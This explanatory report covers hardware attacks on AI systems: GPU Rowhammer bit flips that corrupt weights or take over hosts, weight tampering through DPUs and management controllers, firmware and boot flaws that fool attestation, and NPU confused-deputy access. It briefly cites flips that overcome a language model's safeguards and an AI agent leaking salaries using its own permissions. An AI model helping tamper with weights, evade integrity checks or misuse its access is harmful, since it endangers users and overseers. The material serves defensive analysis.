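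The other 15 possible flips change the weight far less. Flipping the sign gives −0.5, the lowest exponent bit gives 1, the highest fraction bit gives 0.75, and the lowest fraction bit gives about 0.5005. Errors of this size in one weight among millions rarely change an answer. The direction of the flip also matters, because the top exponent bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2, which covers most weights in a trained model. A cell that can only flip from 1 to 0 therefore does no harm when it holds that bit in such a weight.

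Lin and colleagues tested this on five image-recognition models, using four of the flips they had found. They made 50 attempts with each flip, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit, and one of these cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly worse than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two changed a bit in the fraction, and one of them lowered the five models' average accuracy only from 71.26% to 71.24%.

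The attack worked only if the attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, error correction was off, and the victim's program reused memory that the attacker had just released.

### From eight flips to control of the machine

A model that gets everything wrong is easy to notice, so an attacker who wants a change to stay hidden usually has to choose which bits to flip. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Coalson and colleagues on overcoming a language model's safeguards with at most 25 targeted flips. GPUHammer offered little choice of bits, because it produced only eight flips in four banks and took 30 hours per bank.

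Three studies from April 2026 got around this by attacking the GPU's page tables, which list the physical location behind each address a program uses. If a flip changes the right entry, one of the attacker's addresses can point to a page table. The attacker can then edit that table to reach any location in GPU memory, including every model weight, and write any value there, regardless of where the weak cells are.

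Hu, Brown and colleagues also tested many more cards in *GDDRHammer*. They found flips on 16 of 17 of NVIDIA's Ampere-generation A6000s and on none of eight cards from the later Ada generation. The 16 cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte tested, ranging from 233 to 4,051, while GPUHammer's method averaged 44 on the same cards. Once they had located a suitable weak cell, the attack took 63 seconds on average and gave an ordinary user's program access to all of the main processor's memory as well as the GPU's.

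The GeForge attack reached the same result by corrupting a different level of the page tables. Wan's *GeForge* reports bit flips on a second model of card, the RTX 3060. Both attacks reach main memory only if the IOMMU is off, since it limits the addresses a device can access. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings.

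ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) describes how an attacker using GPUBreach first takes over GPU memory and then exploits flaws in NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the main processor. The attack works even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU writes only to buffers it is allowed to use, and the driver mishandles the malicious data in them.

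Secondary accounts differ on which April study found 1,171 flips and which found 202. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026) attributes the 1,171 to GeForge, on an RTX 3060. This is almost certainly right, because Hu and colleagues did not test that card in the GDDRHammer paper. The 202 figure matches none of that paper's totals, so it probably comes from GeForge too.

GPUThor followed in August 2026. Earlier attacks had opened decoy rows about as often as the rows meant to cause bit flips. GPUThor opened the latter up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did, producing between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four Ampere cards. With error correction off, the whole attack, from searching for weak cells to controlling the host machine, took about a minute.

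The flip rates below come from the comparison in the GPUThor paper, which scales up counts from parts of each card's memory.

| Study | Cards with flips | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | One flip ruins an image model |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 758 | Control of GPU and main memory, IOMMU off |
| GeForge (April 2026) | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 | The same |
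| GPUBreach (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host with error correction on (A6000 only) |

### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA's advice after GPUHammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra check bits with the data, and the memory controller uses them to find and repair errors. A small version with four data bits, a, b, c and d, shows how. The three check bits are

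p₁ = a + b + d, p₂ = a + c + d, p₃ = b + c + d

where the sums keep only whether the total is odd or even. If b flips, p₁ and p₃ no longer match the data but p₂ does. No other single flip gives that pattern, so the controller knows that b is wrong and flips it back. One more check bit records whether all seven bits together have an odd or even total.

Two flips leave the overall total unchanged but make at least one of the other checks fail, so the controller detects an error but cannot locate it. Three flips can be worse because they can produce the same result as a single flip. If a, b and d all flip, only p₁ and the overall total fail to match, exactly as if p₁ alone had flipped. The controller then changes p₁, which was correct, reports one corrected error and passes on three wrong data bits.

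NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code (ECC) its GPUs use. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they saw that one check byte covers 16 bytes of data, enough for eight FP16 weights. The check bytes take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card. In the GPUHammer tests by Lin and colleagues, ECC slowed AI workloads by 3% to 10%. ECC is off by default on cards like the A6000 because of this lost memory and speed.

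ECC was enough to stop the first four attacks in practice because their flips were so sparse that two seldom fell in the same 16 bytes. GPUThor's flips are dense enough for this to happen. In tests on four of an A6000's 384 banks with ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the controller detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that it wrongly reported as repaired. A single silent error is too little evidence to estimate a rate.

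An attacker could also use the detected errors. On this card the GPU stops all work after such an error and needs a reset, so causing one an hour could keep a cloud server out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The shutdown also comes up to 10 milliseconds late, and programs can keep using the corrupted data during that time. In 26 of the 94 cases, the error was of a kind that an attacker could use to corrupt a page table. Lin and colleagues used a detected error this way to take control of the host with the IOMMU off, and used the silent error to take control with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable cells took about four days, but the attack itself took less than two minutes.

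The paper's evidence that the attack defeats ECC covers only the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack does so on all four cards. The researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. They estimated from the bit flips they saw that the A5000 would do worse than the A6000. They told NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company asked them to wait until 25 August before publishing, then issued a security notice on 21 August.

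ECC is still worth turning on. It increases the time needed to find a usable bit flip on an A6000 from under a minute to days, and it produces crashes and error counts that an administrator can see.

### Which memory is vulnerable

All the published bit flips are on cards with GDDR6, memory mounted on the circuit board around the GPU. Large data-centre accelerators such as the H100 and B200 instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor.

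| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards tested without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

Hu and colleagues list the memory of their Ada workstation cards as GDDR6X, while Lin and colleagues list it as GDDR6. Either way, nobody has reported bit flips on an Ada card.

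A failed attack is weak evidence that a card is safe. Before GDDRHammer, the A6000 appeared to have eight weak cells in four banks. Two rounds of improvements to the attack raised the card's flip rate by a factor of 7,000. Stacked memory isn't immune in principle. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests on separate HBM2 chips in which bits flipped after around 20,000 row openings.

The H100's memory has a second layer of error correction inside the memory chips. According to *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about GDDRHammer and GeForge, this probably masks single bit flips on the A100 and H100, but future attacks that flip several bits at once may get past it. ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* lists the H100 and B200 among the products for which NVIDIA recommends ECC, though this doesn't mean that anyone has successfully attacked them.

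How operators share GPUs also affects the risk. The attacker's program has to run on the same GPU as the victim's or, to take over the host, at least on the same machine. NVIDIA's confidential mode gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which keeps other customers' programs out of its memory. The GPUHammer team expected this to block their attack on another customer's model but did not test it. The mode would not protect against malicious code already running inside the customer's own virtual machine.

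### A valid report about a machine with the wrong weights

Suppose a hospital's server passes all its start-up checks at 9:00, including the loading program's check of the weights. At 11:00, a bit flip in GPU memory changes one weight from 0.5 to 32,768. When the hospital requests a new report from the GPU at 11:05, every record in it still matches, because none of them covers the weights.

The report and the loader's statement that the weights were correct at nine are both true. But the machine now computes f(θ′, x), where θ′ is the altered set of weights, so tests of the model with θ no longer apply to it. Neither more frequent attestation nor Microsoft's lease on access to the weights would help, because the evidence still matches. If the hospital restarts the server, the loader brings in a correct copy of the weights, and the altered copy, which an investigator would want to examine,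 is lost.

### Checking the weights again

The obvious remedy is to repeat the hash while the model is running. If the weights take up 40 GB and the GPU can read 700 GB per second, reading them once takes about 57 milliseconds, so reading them every minute would use about 0.1% of the GPU's time. Hashing them would take more time, since a cryptographic hash needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte. A simple checksum needs less arithmetic and would catch a stray bit flip, but an attacker who can choose the new values could make the checksum match.

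Re-hashing detects any change still present at the time of the check, however small its effect on the answers, but it cannot retract answers the model has already given. With a check every minute, a bit flip at a random moment goes undetected for 30 seconds on average. A gate or a vehicle acts on each answer immediately, so it would also need a limit on its actions.

Periodic re-hashing is a good defence against accidental errors and attacks like GPUHammer, but a poor one against the attacks of 2026, in which the attacker controls the page tables. The attacker could restore the original weights just before each check, or direct the checking program to a clean copy elsewhere in memory. Keeping the expected hash on another machine doesn't solve this, because the program still reads the weights through the page tables.

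An operator can also run the same request on two GPUs and compare the answers. This catches errors outside the weights as well, such as a flip in the program or in an intermediate result, and an attacker would have to make matching changes on both machines. It doubles the computation required. The two GPUs must do their arithmetic in the same order, because rounding can otherwise produce small differences between healthy machines, and an operator who tolerates those differences will miss small errors.

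Duplicating only a sample of requests saves money but makes detection depend on how often the fault changes an answer. If the operator duplicates a share p of requests, and the fault changes a share q of answers, the chance of missing it over n requests is

(1 − pq)ⁿ

If p is 1% and a fault changes every answer, the chance of missing it over 500 requests is below 1%. If an attacker plants a change that affects one answer in 10,000, the operator will need a million requests on average to catch it. A re-hash would find that change at the next check, unless the attacker had hidden it.

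Administrators can also watch the GPU's error counts, since a sudden rise may mean someone is hammering the memory. Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that the GPU retires a damaged row after a detected error but not after a silent one.

Preventing the flips would take changes to the memory hardware. Hu and colleagues favour counting how often each row opens and pausing other work to refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The GDDR6 standard already includes a command that gives a chip extra time for such refreshes. DDR5, the current memory for PCs and servers, has the same command, but the studies Hu and colleagues cite found that processors' memory controllers don't use it.

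## Management controllers and network cards: the 2026 demonstration of weight tampering

The Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory start from a program on the same machine as the model. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a different route to the weights, through a server's data processing unit (DPU) and management controller (BMC), which already have privileged access to the server. An attacker who controls either one doesn't need an account on the server's operating system.

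### What the demonstration changed

Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered the weights of a model on an NVIDIA platform, which greatly raised the probability the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second test, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said the user would not notice it. Lyngaas (2026) reported the demonstration for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers*, and Scripps News carried the full story.

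The CNN story does not name the model or give the probabilities before and after. It attributes only the Taiwan result to altered weights. An attacker who controls the DPU can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. In terms of f(θ, x), the chest-pain answer could therefore have come from a change to the program f, the weights θ or the user's question x.

A small example shows how an attacker could confine a change to one topic. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" is

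p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = r + w × t

where t is 1 if the question is about Taiwan and 0 otherwise, w is a weight, and r stands for everything else that affects the answer. With r = −2.94 and w = 0, p is 5%. If the attacker changes w to 4, p rises to 74%. Answers to questions with t = 0 stay exactly the same, so a tester could ask thousands of questions about other topics and find nothing wrong. In a real model a topic involves many weights, and the attacker would first have to work out which ones to change.

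Hashing the weights again would reliably expose the change only if the check ran somewhere the DPU can't reach.

The CNN story also describes a dangerous answer with no sign of tampering. In spring 2026, a US military analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest of a Chinese ship. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components, and the US military almost boarded the ship because of the resulting intelligence report. If the chatbot's hardware was sound, it would have passed every integrity check.

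### The conditions and NVIDIA's reply

The attacker generally needs network access to the DPU or the BMC, and certain protections have to be off. The attack also takes some technical skill. Eclypsium thinks states such as China, Russia and the US could use it against a chosen target, and that it would also work on other makers' hardware.

NVIDIA's spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know. The spokesperson added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration, so "hypothetical" is an odd word to use. The two companies are close on the substance. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist, and says that their effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used".

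The protection NVIDIA means is probably the IOMMU. It is off by default, according to Schneier on Security, and the motherboards with the December 2025 flaw wrongly reported it as active. The seriousness of Eclypsium's finding depends largely on how many AI servers run without the IOMMU, and the CNN story does not give that number.

Even a working IOMMU would not stop a hijacked DPU from altering weights that arrive over the network, but a loading program that hashes the weights on arrival would detect the change. A confidential virtual machine would also help.

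Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a sales document for the US Department of War, offers a product that compares a machine's firmware with a database of 15 million known good images. At CNN's request, two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings, which is a weaker test than repeating the attack, and called them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks are fundamentally the same as any other attack through direct memory access (DMA). His remark supports Eclypsium's claim that the attack works and NVIDIA's claim that it is not new.

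The demonstration supports the claim that attackers could change the weights by compromising a part that can write to memory or control the start-up. The summary of *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) overstates this by extending it to any component. A power supply, for example, normally has no path to the memory.

### Secure boot on the network card

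In the conference talk *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael also present a way around secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the DPU in the DGX B300. They used it to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that takes control while the card is starting. They then launched a DMA attack on the server from the card. The October demonstration probably builds on this work, since it follows the same path from the DPU to the server's memory.

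BlueField's start-up has two layers of checks. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the lower layer starts from read-only code and a key hash in the chip's fuses, and there "should be no way to interrupt or bypass" this root of trust with changes made while the card runs. NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot* describes the upper layer, which checks the signatures of boot loaders and important operating system files. Lyakhov and Michael bypassed the upper layer, so their result does not show that the fuses or the read-only code failed. But an attacker who gets past the upper layer can control the card's software without tampering with the lower one.

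A compromised card does more harm when other parts rely on it. Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot* describes a product that uses a BlueField-3 as the root of trust for a whole server. The card checks the server's firmware, operating system and network settings before it lets the server join the network. Armada points out that the card stays protected even if someone compromises the server's firmware. NVIDIA likewise argues that attackers can't bypass security policies that BlueField enforces, because the card is isolated from the server. Both arguments hold only for an attacker who starts on the server, because an attacker who controls the card also controls the checks on the server.

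The card's security also depends on the owner's settings. The card has its own BMC, and the steps in NVIDIA's *DPU Mode Installation* include changing the default password and switching to "zero-trust" mode, which keeps the server's administrator from controlling the card. The last step, marked optional, is to disable secure boot.

### Flaws in management controllers

According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the company's offensive security team analyzed BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies much of the server industry. Without the source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

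Many of the faults were in the BMC's security measures. The time the BMC took to answer a login attempt revealed how much of a username was correct. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but stored the keys alongside them. A fault in the login code let an attacker run programs on the BMC without a password, and the firmware lacked the standard defences that make such faults hard to exploit.

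The team then used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to get into the server's operating system without a password. They also showed that the BMC could write to the chip that stores the server's firmware settings, and they used this to turn off Secure Boot without needing a fault in its signature check. Measured boot normally records whether Secure Boot is on, so a verifier that compared the measurements could have detected the change.

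AMI patched the vulnerabilities. NVIDIA advises operators to put BMCs on an isolated network, never expose them to the internet, and log changes to their firmware and settings. A separate flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, CVE-2024-54085, let attackers skip the login. CISA added that flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025.

Signed updates should at least prevent an intruder from leaving altered firmware on a BMC. Two flaws in Supermicro's BMCs, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, defeated this protection. Binarly, which sells firmware-security software, said in a press release that the flaws let attackers install malicious firmware that is difficult to remove. Its chief executive blamed small mistakes in validation logic. Binarly also warned that malicious firmware can remain after a server is prepared in the usual way for its next user. On a rented GPU server, firmware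 installed by one customer could then give that customer access to the next customer's model.

### How many controllers attackers can reach

The usual advice for all these flaws is to isolate the management network, but many operators have not done so. Many BMCs accept an older set of remote commands called IPMI, which has a known design fault. Before anyone logs in, the BMC sends out a value computed from the account's password. An attacker can then test guesses on another computer until one produces the same value.

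The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI commands on the public internet, of which 24,650 gave out password hashes before login. More than 30% of the hashes matched passwords from common word lists or predictable factory formats. Some of the machines belonged to GPU providers that still used the factory password. No patch exists because the fault is in the standard, so operators have to turn IPMI off or keep outsiders from reaching it.

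HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, got a similar result. His scan found about 51,000 devices that answered IPMI, and 23,000 to 25,000 of them gave out a password value, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. In August 2026, he also disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in management controllers from eight vendors. CNN reported that these vulnerabilities offer a way into the systems that Eclypsium attacked. Supermicro introduced one of them in a security fix, when it added a fixed password to stop the leak of password values. Attackers could use the fixed password to get past the login.

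Moore estimated that an intruder could get into about 12% of BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password, and that the new vulnerabilities he found raised this to about a third. For BMCs on the internet, the share was lower, rising from about 8% to 21%. These increases show how much earlier estimates had missed, because the machines had not changed. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives different figures. It reports that 54% of 86,000 BMCs on the internet had at least one of the flaws he found, and that 29% of more than 120,000 internal ones had a critical vulnerability. These percentages include BMCs whether or not an attacker must log in to use their flaws, and many of the flaws do require a login.

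Isolation can also fail by accident. In many servers, the BMC and the main machine share one network port. If the settings reset, the BMC can pick up an address on whatever network the port is plugged into, and an administrator may not notice the change. Open-source firmware can be vulnerable too. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in the IPMI code of OpenBMC, an open-source project that Supermicro uses in its newest servers. The flaws let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges.

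### Flaws in the server's boot firmware

Two flaws from 2026 affect UEFI, the standard firmware that starts PCs and servers. The first involves the UEFI Shell, a diagnostic program that can read and change memory directly. According to CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026), many manufacturers leave the shell in their firmware for support work and hide it when Secure Boot is on by deleting its entry from the list of boot options.

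Lyakhov found that an attacker with administrator rights could create several entries for the shell. Gigabyte traced the fault to the deletion step and confirmed that the corrected firmware removes every matching entry. The fault affected makers who had hidden the shell but still included it. Insyde, another firmware maker, said most of its customers were unaffected because they don't include the shell among the code that can run unsigned under Secure Boot. Of the 22 companies on CERT/CC's list, four were affected and two were not. The other 16 were still listed as "unknown" in September, five months after CERT/CC had contacted most of them.

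The second flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in EDK II, the open-source firmware code that most suppliers build their products on. Infobae reports that Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found it, that it had been there for 16 years, and that its severity is 9.5 out of 10. When a server starts over the network instead of from its own disk, the firmware copies certain error messages into a 504-byte space. It doesn't limit their length correctly, so a longer message overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who knows the exact firmware version can use this to run code before Secure Boot takes effect.

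The flaw also undermines attestation, as the formula for measured boot shows. Let m₀ be the running value when the firmware is ready to start the operating system's loader, a the approved loader and b the attacker's. An honest machine records

m₁ = H(m₀ ‖ H(a))

and then runs a. Hijacked firmware can record the same H(a) and then run b. The security chip stores the hashes that firmware sends it and never sees the code, so it ends up with the same m₁. It then signs a report that a verifier will accept, even though the key is genuine and nobody has stolen it.

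The injected code disappears when the machine restarts, but it may first install something that survives the restart. Sources differ on where an attacker has to be. Infobae reports that the message can come from any distance across a network, while Root.cz's *Šestnáct let stará chyba v implementaci UEFI umožňuje spuštění kódu* states that the attacker needs access to the network near the target. Both can be true, because the message only has to reach the starting machine's address, but operators usually start machines over private networks.

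Machines that boot only from their own disks are safe, and Root.cz advises turning off network boot where nobody needs it. The Albanian news article *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit* cites Ars Technica as reporting no evidence of attacks so far. Intel told Ars Technica that it knew of no affected products among those it still supports. The researchers who found the flaw had planned to publish in January, but AMI revealed it by posting a fix publicly before most manufacturers had updates ready.

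CERT/CC has also warned of other flaws in the same network code, which can also be exploited only when network start-up is on. Turning the feature off protects against all of them, including undiscovered ones, while a patch protects only against known flaws. Operators of large clusters often rely on network start-up to install software on thousands of machines, so many will have to use patches and a closely guarded network instead.

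### Monitoring services open to the internet

GPU servers also run software that lets administrators monitor them. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes each GPU's model, identification number, temperature, workload and errors over the network. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that Lava found more than 2,000 servers with this service open to the internet without a password. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations. Four scans between March and May 2026 found more than 12,000 GPUs on them, including B300s and H100s, worth an estimated $100 million in total.

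About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging functions that let outsiders use up the service's memory until it crashed. Lava found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official version, having first assumed that operators had misconfigured the service. NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 28 July 2026. Leaving the debugging functions out of the released product would have prevented the crashes, and a private network would also have kept outsiders from the data.

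An attacker could use the flaw in Nvidia's monitoring tool to crash the monitoring and might be able to slow other work on the same server, but the flaw does not give access to a model's weights. The headline of Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* overstates these findings. Crashing the monitoring would, however, also hide the GPU error counts that can reveal a Rowhammer attack. Lava found a second monitoring tool, Node Exporter, on 12,096 public machines with high-speed network cards. It revealed the cards' firmware versions and, on some machines, details of the boot firmware. An attacker would need that kind of information to exploit the flaw in EDK II.

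Responsibility for the exposed services was often unclear. The cloud provider Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had installed all 71 public DCGM Exporters on its machines. Lava's chief technology officer told Cybernews that providers are expanding faster than they can secure their systems, and that customers often don't know what they are exposing.

| Case | Part that failed | Measure that would have helped |
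|---|---|---|
| Eclypsium's demonstration | Memory protection, which was off | Turning on the IOMMU, isolating the management network |
| BlueField-3 bypass | Secure boot on the card | A correct signature check |
| AMI's 18 vulnerabilities | Login, password storage and control of the Secure Boot setting | Isolating the management network, removing unneeded commands |
| CVE-2024-54085 (AMI) | Login | Isolating the management network |
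| Supermicro flaws | Check on new firmware | A correct signature check |
| UEFI Shell | The step that hides the shell | Removing the shell |
| CVE-2026-97631 (EDK II) | Length check in the network code | Turning off network start-up |
| DCGM Exporter | Debugging functions left open, no login | Removing those functions, isolating the service |

Signature checks and isolated networks are among the remedies, but both have failed in practice. Removing a function is more reliable because nobody has to configure it correctly afterwards. But operators of thousands of servers can't remove remote management, so they also need sound login and signature checks.

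### What US rules ask for

Eclypsium briefed CISA and the National Security Agency on its findings. The US government had already set several security requirements for AI hardware, which Eclypsium summarises in its sales document. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 calls for a security framework for the AI technology that the Department of War buys. According to the summary, the framework covers supply chain weaknesses, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data and tampering, and extends to the hardware and firmware used to develop or run AI.

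National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, concerns systems already in use. According to Eclypsium, one of its main aims is to stop any company or foreign adversary from disabling, degrading or modifying without authorisation a system that troops depend on. An executive order three days earlier directed the department, the National Security Agency and CISA to prioritise defending national security systems that host advanced AI.

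NIST provides more technical guidance. Eclypsium cites NIST's SP 800-223, which covers high-performance computers, on the problem of cleaning a machine between users. Its companion, SP 800-234, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to these computers.

Eclypsium benefits from a broad reading of these rules, so its summary is weak evidence of exactly what they require. The company also claims that its product satisfies section 1513 by continuously scanning and verifying the machines that run AI models. Comparing firmware with known good images should catch a malicious image on a Supermicro BMC, but it would miss an attack through the EDK II flaw that changed only memory, and it would not detect a factory password.

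The memorandum's reference to companies matters because even a manufacturer's signed update is unauthorised if the military has not agreed to install it. Altering a model's weights through a DPU would also be an unauthorised modification, even if no firmware changed. Purchasing rules alone can't prevent either. A server can meet every requirement on the day of delivery and become vulnerable a year later, when someone resets its BMC and the shared port is on the wrong network.

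## AI chips in phones and edge devices: wide memory access and boot code that cannot be repaired

Unlike a server, which usually runs software its operator chose, a phone runs apps from dozens of companies that its owner knows little about. Several of those apps may use the same neural processor (NPU). Because the NPU usually shares memory with the apps and the operating system, it can let one app reach another's data, even when every chip is genuine and all the firmware is the maker's own.

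### The confused deputy

In a confused deputy attack, a program that lacks permission to do something gets a more privileged component to do it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example involving an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools). An employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks the company's agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the database for its administrative work, and it answers using its own permissions instead of the employee's.

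The paper also states the condition formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a requester and a resource. A user u can misuse a deputy d to reach a resource r when

(u, r) ∉ R and (d, r) ∈ R

and d opens r because u asked. A check on d is useless here because d always passes. The check has to be on u.

On a phone, u is an app, d is the NPU and r is a page of memory. The main processor keeps apps apart by giving each one its own page tables, so an app has no address that leads to another app's private memory. Danduri, in *Speed Kills*, a talk that uses software from the chip maker NXP as its example, explains why the NPU has no such separation. A request to it goes through these steps:

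1. When the device starts, the NPU's driver builds page tables for the NPU and tells it where they are.
2. An app that wants to run a model writes commands into a shared area of memory. In Danduri's example, the input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and the output is a list of 1,001 scores.
3. The driver adds the app's input and output buffers to the NPU's page tables and submits the commands.
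4. The NPU carries out the commands and writes the scores where the app can read them.

All apps share one set of NPU page tables. The NPU has no record of which app sent a command or which memory that app may use. Suppose a photo app has pages 100 to 149, and a banking app that recognises the user's face has pages 200 to 219. If the photo app sends a command to copy page 205 to page 120, the NPU finds both pages in its tables and makes the copy. The photo app can then read the banking app's data from page 120.

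Some designs also map whole regions of memory to the NPU for speed, which exposes more than the apps' buffers. Danduri points out that even a design that protects the operating system's memory leaves apps exposed to one another. The attacker doesn't need to install a malicious app, because a fault that corrupts four bytes in a legitimate app is enough.

An IOMMU alone doesn't solve this, because it checks whether the NPU may use a page, and in the example the NPU may use both apps' pages. To separate the apps, the IOMMU would need a different table for each one, and the NPU would have to label every access with the app it was for.

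The photo app could use the same route to alter the banking app's model, because the model's weights are also in the shared memory. If the photo app gets the NPU to overwrite them, the banking app will use the altered weights, even though the hash was correct at loading.

### Six of seven accelerators

In May 2026, The New Indian Express reported that researchers from New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, had tested seven AI accelerators from major vendors. On six of them, a malicious app could make the accelerator carry out privileged operations for it. The researchers said the flaw affected more than 128 system-on-chip designs, which combine processors, accelerators and other parts on one chip, and potentially more than 100 million devices.

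The newspaper does not name the vendors, describe the tests or explain how the researchers got the two totals, and it reports no replies or fixes from the vendors. Still, six of the seven accelerators failed, which suggests a common design habit rather than one company's mistake. This fits Danduri's account of vendors sharing memory to make models run faster.

The totals need more caution. One accelerator design can go into many chips, and each chip into many products, so a count of products that contain the part can grow very large without further testing. The count would also treat a phone that accepts apps from anyone the same as a doorbell that runs only its maker's software, even though an attacker would first have to find another fault that let them send commands to the doorbell's NPU.

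### Checking the commands

One of the two fixes Danduri proposes is for the driver to check every address in a command before the NPU receives it. The driver is part of the operating system and knows which app is calling, so it can check the app's permissions. It would have to make a private copy of the commands first, because otherwise an app could change them after the check. Danduri notes that vendors might have to open up the closed code that builds the commands.

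The other fix is to change the NPU's firmware so that it checks with the main processor that a command may use a region of memory before reading or writing there. Either fix adds work each time a model runs, and vendors chose shared memory to avoid this kind of work. A phone maker can deliver a new driver in an ordinary software update, but it can update the NPU's firmware only if the chip accepts the new version.

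Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) describes a policy that restricts the commands apps can send to the Mali GPU, an accelerator that Arm designs for phones and other small devices. The policy blocks old commands and debugging commands on production phones, and it limits performance-measuring commands to developers' tools and apps marked as debuggable. Ordinary apps keep the commands they need. Google introduced the policy in stages and monitored real use to avoid breaking legitimate apps.

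This policy is a good example of limiting the functions an attacker can reach. A fault in a debugging command is much less useful to an attacker whose app can't send that command. But the policy would not stop a confused deputy attack that uses the same commands every app sends to run a model.

### Mali GPUs and unsigned firmware

A Mali GPU contains a small microcontroller that schedules work and manages memory. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can use this microcontroller to break several trusted execution environments for GPUs, including StrongBox and CAGE. These designs encrypt or isolate a program's data and trust only the parts of the system that seem essential to security. Their designers left out the microcontroller, although it can access the protected memory.

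The operating system loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary folder when the GPU starts, and nothing checks its signature. An attacker who controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, can therefore replace the firmware. On most phones, that attacker already has little left to gain, but a trusted execution environment is supposed to protect its contents even from someone who controls the kernel.

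*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that the malicious firmware can copy protected data at more than 40 MB per second. At that rate, it could steal a 4 GB model in 100 seconds. It can also change a model's results, for example by giving an image a different label, while the device appears to work normally. The attacker changes the function f in f(θ, x) but leaves the weights θ intact, so hashing the weights again would not reveal the change.

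Hasan writes that the weakness also affects cloud accelerators. The attack on Mali should not work in the same form on NVIDIA's H100, because that GPU accepts only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature.

### How FAARM checks the firmware

Hasan's proposed defence, FAARM, moves the decision about firmware from the kernel to the secure monitor. This is a small program with the highest privilege level on an Arm processor, and the kernel can't alter it. The kernel's driver still fetches the firmware, but only the monitor can install it:

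1. The driver hands over a package that contains the firmware, a manifest with its version number, and the vendor's signature.
2. The monitor hashes the firmware. It then uses a public key stored in the device to check the signature, which covers both the hash and the manifest.
3. It compares the version number with a stored counter and refuses the package unless the number is higher.
4. It writes the firmware to the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory against the driver.
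5. It sets the counter to the new version number.

Step 3 of the published procedure wrongly refuses firmware with the same version number as the last one accepted. A device loads its GPU firmware at every start, so a phone that accepted version 7 on Monday would refuse it when it restarts on Tuesday. The monitor should accept an equal version number and refuse only a lower one.

The order of the steps may also leave the firmware open to tampering. The monitor hashes the package before writing it to protected memory. Unless the monitor first makes a private copy, a compromised kernel on another processor core could change the firmware between the check and the write. Hasan intends the monitor to carry out the whole sequence without interference, but a real implementation would need that copy.

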